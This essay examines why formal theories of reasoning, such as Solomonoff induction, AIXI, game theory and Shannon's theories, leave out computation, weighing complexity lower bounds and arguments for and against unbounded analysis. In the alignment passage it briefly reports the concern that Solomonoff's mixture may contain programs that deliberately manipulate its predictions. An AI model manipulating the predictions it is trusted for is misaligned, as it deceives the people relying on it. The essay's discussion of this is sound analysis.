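One reason to leave out computation is that the results then depend on fewer arbitrary choices. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape. Adding a second tape doesn't change what it can compute, but it can change how long the computation takes. To check whether a text of n characters reads the same backward, a one-tape machine has to move back and forth between the two ends, which takes on the order of n² steps. A two-tape machine can copy the text first and needs only on the order of n steps. For a million characters, that is roughly a million steps instead of a trillion. A theorist who sets an exact time limit therefore also has to choose a machine, and another choice could lead to a different theorem.

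A coarse limit avoids most of this difficulty. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* points out that the line between polynomial and exponential time is the same for almost every model of computation, with quantum computers as a possible exception. A polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time. But the line is stable only because it ignores constants and exponents, which determine whether anyone can run the program.

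This explanation fits Solomonoff induction well, since changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to the predictor's total loss. It doesn't fit AIXI, whose behaviour can depend entirely on the machine even though its mixture covers all programs. It also doesn't explain the theories of Savage and Nash, which don't involve programs.

Another explanation is that theorists have proved few lower bounds, which are theorems that any method of solving a given problem needs at least a certain amount of computation. A short diagonal argument shows that no program can solve the halting problem, but many of the corresponding questions about programs limited to polynomial time are open. So much of the evidence for intractability in the table therefore depends on unproved assumptions, such as P ≠ NP or the security of some encryption scheme. A theorist who wants an unconditional result about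 what reasoners cannot do has a good reason to ignore time.

Part of the difficulty is that computational hardness is hard to prove. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich examined the methods that theorists had used to prove lower bounds for circuits. They showed that any such method that worked for general circuits would also provide a fast test for telling pseudorandom functions from random ones. If strong encryption exists, there is no such test, so those methods cannot work for general circuits.

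*Paradigms for computation*, which appeared before the results of November 2026, states that the theory of lower bounds on circuits "basically doesn't exist". That is less true now. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's paper shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications, for some constant c > 0. Aaronson explains that Anthropic's proof and OpenAI's both seem to compress a circuit and then apply a diagonal argument, which should let them avoid Razborov and Rudich's obstacle. A day later, OpenAI proved two more lower bounds, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. The best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, the one OpenAI had reached in October. The Fourier transform takes roughly n√log n operations, and a new method achieves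 this.

The bound for the permanent is also asymptotic. If c were 1 and the logarithm were in base 2, it would require about three million operations for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, or about three per entry. The best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The bound would not exceed n³ until n passed 134 million. It rules out a polynomial-time circuit without showing that the problem is hard at any size people encounter.

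Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then rose to 96% after the new theorem. He now feels that a proof is not far away. Lance Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in December that he considers P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and he advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

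The shortage of lower bounds helps explain why recent work on limited reasoners contains so many conditional theorems. It can't explain why Nash and Savage left out computation in the early 1950s, because Edmonds did not propose his definition of a good algorithm until 1965.

### Existence proofs and leftover puzzles

For the older theories, a better explanation is that it can be much easier to prove that something exists than to find it. In the board game Hex, for example, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. Nash proved in the late 1940s that it is the first player.

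Suppose the second player in Hex had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy required a space the first player already occupied, any other move would do, because an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof takes a few lines and works for boards of every size, but it doesn't identify a winning move. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that determining who can win from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete.

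Several theories in the table have short proofs because they prove that something exists without showing how to find it. A bounded-optimal program exists because a finite set of programs must contain a best one, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game. This explanation does not cover every theory in the table. The 3-SAT result, for example, consists of an explicit method.

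Ben Recht's *Applied Pure Mathematics* (2026) offers a social explanation, which it credits to a 2014 talk by Shahar Mendelson. Researchers often build an elaborate mathematical model to solve a practical problem. The model creates new puzzles that have little connection with the original problem, and dozens of later papers solve them after people have forgotten why the model was built. Recht's example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Recht learned nothing about fluids from the solution. Recht later called complexity theory probably the best example of such forgetting.

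This account is better at explaining why idealisations last than how they begin. Shannon discussed both perfect and imperfect chess in the same paper. Valiant's definition of learning limited the number of steps, and Savage warned about large worlds. Later researchers dropped these restrictions, perhaps partly because the problems were cleaner without them.

Recht also describes a theory that was useful even though its assumptions were too unrealistic for engineers to apply it directly. Compressed sensing is the study of whether a device can capture an image with only about as many measurements as its compressed file has bytes, instead of recording everything and compressing it afterwards. The theorems relied on conditions that nobody could verify or on impractical measuring equipment. Even so, they gave engineers shared design principles and led to faster MRI scans.

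### The case for assuming unlimited computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends unbounded analysis as a test of understanding. He argues that if someone cannot describe a program that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power, they are confused about what the problem involves.

Yudkowsky's example is an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because gears can only imitate something like algebra, where each step follows necessarily from the one before, and chess moves don't follow that way. Poe lacked the idea of searching through the possible moves. Once Shannon had described that search, programmers at least knew which computation they had to speed up. Yudkowsky thinks research on safe AI is still at Poe's stage, since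 nobody can write a program that would be a benevolent AI even on an impossibly large computer.

*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) makes a related argument about where to direct effort in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It compares this work to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. Gas stations are everywhere, so the driver can ignore them and plan around the roads, but someone with an electric car has to plan around charging stations. Computing power and data are becoming cheaper, so a researcher can treat them like gas stations. If a design would still go wrong with perfect predictions, the remaining problem is probably a hard one.

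In the discussion below the essay, John Maxwell objects that some failures might appear only when computation is unlimited. For example, Solomonoff's mixture is suspected to contain programs that would deliberately manipulate its predictions. johnswentworth replies that unlimited computation permits Solomonoff induction but does not require it. Removing a constraint leaves every earlier solution available, so a problem can't be harder without the constraint than with it.

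That reply is correct when a single solver faces a fixed problem, but it can fail in games, because removing a limit from every player also gives each new ways to deviate. Neyman's two automata, for example, can cooperate in equilibrium only because their memory is limited.

The argument also assumes that computation is the easy part, but in five rows of the table the main obstacle is intractability. With unlimited computing power, one could find a Nash equilibrium or a rule that fits the data by trying every possibility, so these problems would count as solved in an analysis that ignores computational limits. The approach is most useful for updateless decision theory, where it shows that faster machines would not supply the missing definition.

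Yudkowsky concedes that unbounded analysis has its own dangers. Nobody can run the programs, so mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. A theorist can also assume away the confusing part of a problem. For example, a theorist might ask how an agent could safely design a successor as capable as itself. The answer is easy if we assume the agent can simulate the successor exactly, but then the agent has to be larger than the successor, which excludes the case of interest. Yudkowsky takes a paper of this kind being too easy to write as a warning sign. The remedy is to turn whatever the theorist assumed away into a new requirement.

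A theorist can also hide the difficulty inside an undefined term. AIXI's formula treats the agent as separate from its environment, so it does not cover an agent that could drop an anvil on its own head. Someone could add a term for "the expected utility of everything that happens to the agent's hardware", but the problem would remain unsolved until they defined that term.

### The case for counting computation from the start

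Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that efficiency matters beyond engineering because some differences in running time are large enough to amount to differences in kind. An example is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

In Aaronson's historical example, Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann in a 1956 letter how long it takes to find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. With unlimited computation, a program can simply check every string up to that length. But Gödel saw that if some machine needed only about n or n² steps, it could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. His question is essentially whether P = NP. By Yudkowsky's test, the problem would count as understood, even though what interested Gödel, how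 long the search must take, remained open.

Cognitive scientists often describe a mental ability as a function from inputs to outputs, discover that the function is NP-hard, and add that the mind must use a shortcut. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that the shortcut computes a different function. The original description and the shortcut predict different answers for some inputs, so an experiment on those inputs that confirms one refutes the other.

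Unless P = NP, any fast method for an NP-hard problem fails on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those in a table, and the method and table together would solve the problem quickly and exactly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that scientists should revise the description until it describes a function that people could compute. If everyday inputs are easier than the worst ones, the theory should specify which inputs it covers.

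Settling for a good-enough answer, as Simon proposed, does not always make a problem tractable. In a 3-SAT formula whose clauses each contain three different variables, setting every variable by coin toss satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average, and a fast method can guarantee that percentage. But Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once. Restricting the inputs can help in such cases. If each clause contains only two variables, a fast method finds a way to satisfy every clause whenever one exists.

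Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford have defended rational models of the mind by comparing people to birds, which fly without knowing any aerodynamics. People may likewise behave as if they had done calculations that they never do. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that NP-hardness applies to every procedure, including unconscious ones. Evolution could in principle have worked out the answers beforehand, but people understand an unlimited variety of new sentences and scenes, too many for all the answers to be stored. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that an intractable theory can be a useful working hypothesis until someone finds the function that people actually compute.

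This objection is convincing against theories that describe how people think, but less so against a theory that serves only as a standard for judging answers.

In 2018 Richard Ngo made a broader criticism of what he called "realism about rationality", the mindset that some simple theoretical framework describes intelligence in general. Momentum in physics has an exact definition that applies everywhere, while an animal's evolutionary fitness depends on many details of its body and surroundings. If intelligence is more like fitness, an exact theory of the ideal reasoner may not help much with real ones. The history of AI seems to support Ngo's view, since engineers trained large networks without a theory that predicted their success. But a few short, exact ideas, such as the rule for learning without regret, do work on real machines.

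Correct theorems can also encourage false predictions. *Paradigms for computation* gives the example of Gödel's proof that no program can list a consistent set of axioms that settles every arithmetical question. The physicist Roger Penrose concluded from this that mathematical understanding cannot be computation. But the theorem concerns a fixed procedure that never makes mistakes, while a learning machine can take in new data and be wrong, as people can. Computers have since become much better at mathematics. The essay recommends testing a framework by imagining real cases that violate its assumptions, because checking its proofs won't reveal this kind of error.

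### Wyeth's criteria for a useful theory

Cole Wyeth, whose essay makes the point about Gödel, accepts that elegant theories of intelligence can be useful and proposes three criteria for recognising them:

- The definitions should be robust. Arbitrary choices in the model should not matter much, and the theory should still work reasonably well when its assumptions are only roughly true.
- An agent should be able to learn whatever the theory leaves open. For example, people who start with different priors often come to agree as they see more of the same data.
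- The theory should have a continuous relaxation, meaning a version in which small changes to the settings produce small changes in the results. Gradient descent can then improve the settings step by step.

In Wyeth's assessment, Solomonoff induction does well on all three criteria, and the training of language models is its continuous version. AIXI does somewhat worse, partly because a bad choice of universal machine can ruin it. Wyeth finds it hard to see a good continuous version of logical induction, although Garrabrant and colleagues' untested proposal to find prices by gradient descent might provide one. Bounded optimality does poorly on the first two criteria, since the best program for one computer may not run on another.

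Wyeth thinks Markov decision processes have probably been far more useful than AIXI, although they are less elegant. In a Markov decision process, the next situation depends only on the current situation and the agent's action. Video games often satisfy this assumption. The assumption allows efficient methods that sometimes work even when it is slightly false.

The third criterion seems too strict as a general requirement. SAT solvers make discrete choices and do not follow gradients, yet engineers rely on them. None of the criteria directly limits computing time, so an uncomputable predictor can do well on all three. The criteria are better suited to finding theories that may inspire a workable method than theories that anyone can apply as they stand.

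### Whether the limit changes the answer

One test of whether an idealisation is harmless is whether a limit on computation changes the answer or only the work needed to reach it. Van Rooij and colleagues propose a minimum condition of this kind for theories of the mind, in which an idealisation is proper only if some fast method can come close to it. They call an idealisation that fails this condition an "overidealization".

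One can set a limit on computation, raise it gradually and compare the results with the ideal answer. Sometimes nobody knows how to do this. For example, it is an open question whether two PrudentBots with the same limit on all their searches cooperate. Ignoring computational limits can also be harmless in one use of a theory and harmful in another, as it is with Shannon's information theory.

In communication over a noisy line, ignoring computational limits does no harm. Suppose the line flips 11% of the bits at random. Shannon proved in 1948 that a sender can communicate reliably at any rate below about half a message bit per transmitted bit, but not at a higher rate. In his proof, the sender uses a random code and the receiver compares the signal with every possible message, which takes about 10³⁰¹ comparisons for a 1,000-bit message. Engineers didn't find practical codes that came close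 to the limit until the 1990s. In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published a type of code that provably approaches it and takes on the order of n log n steps to decode n transmitted bits, or roughly 40 million steps for two million bits. A phone therefore has the same maximum rate as a receiver with unlimited computing power, and Shannon's theorem gave the right figure decades before anyone could reach it.

Encryption is the harmful case. Shannon proved in 1949 that a cipher can hide a message perfectly only if the secret key has at least as much entropy as the message. By that measure, public-key encryption hides nothing from an eavesdropper, because the public key and the encrypted text together determine the message. But as far as anyone knows, an eavesdropper with any realistic amount of computing power learns practically nothing about a message encrypted with a well-designed system. Anyone who applied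 Shannon's measure to real eavesdroppers in the early 1970s would have wrongly concluded that public-key encryption was impossible.

Shannon's measure leaves out computation. This does not affect the maximum rate over a noisy channel, because noise destroys information. It does matter for encryption, which preserves the information and makes computation the only obstacle to reading the message.
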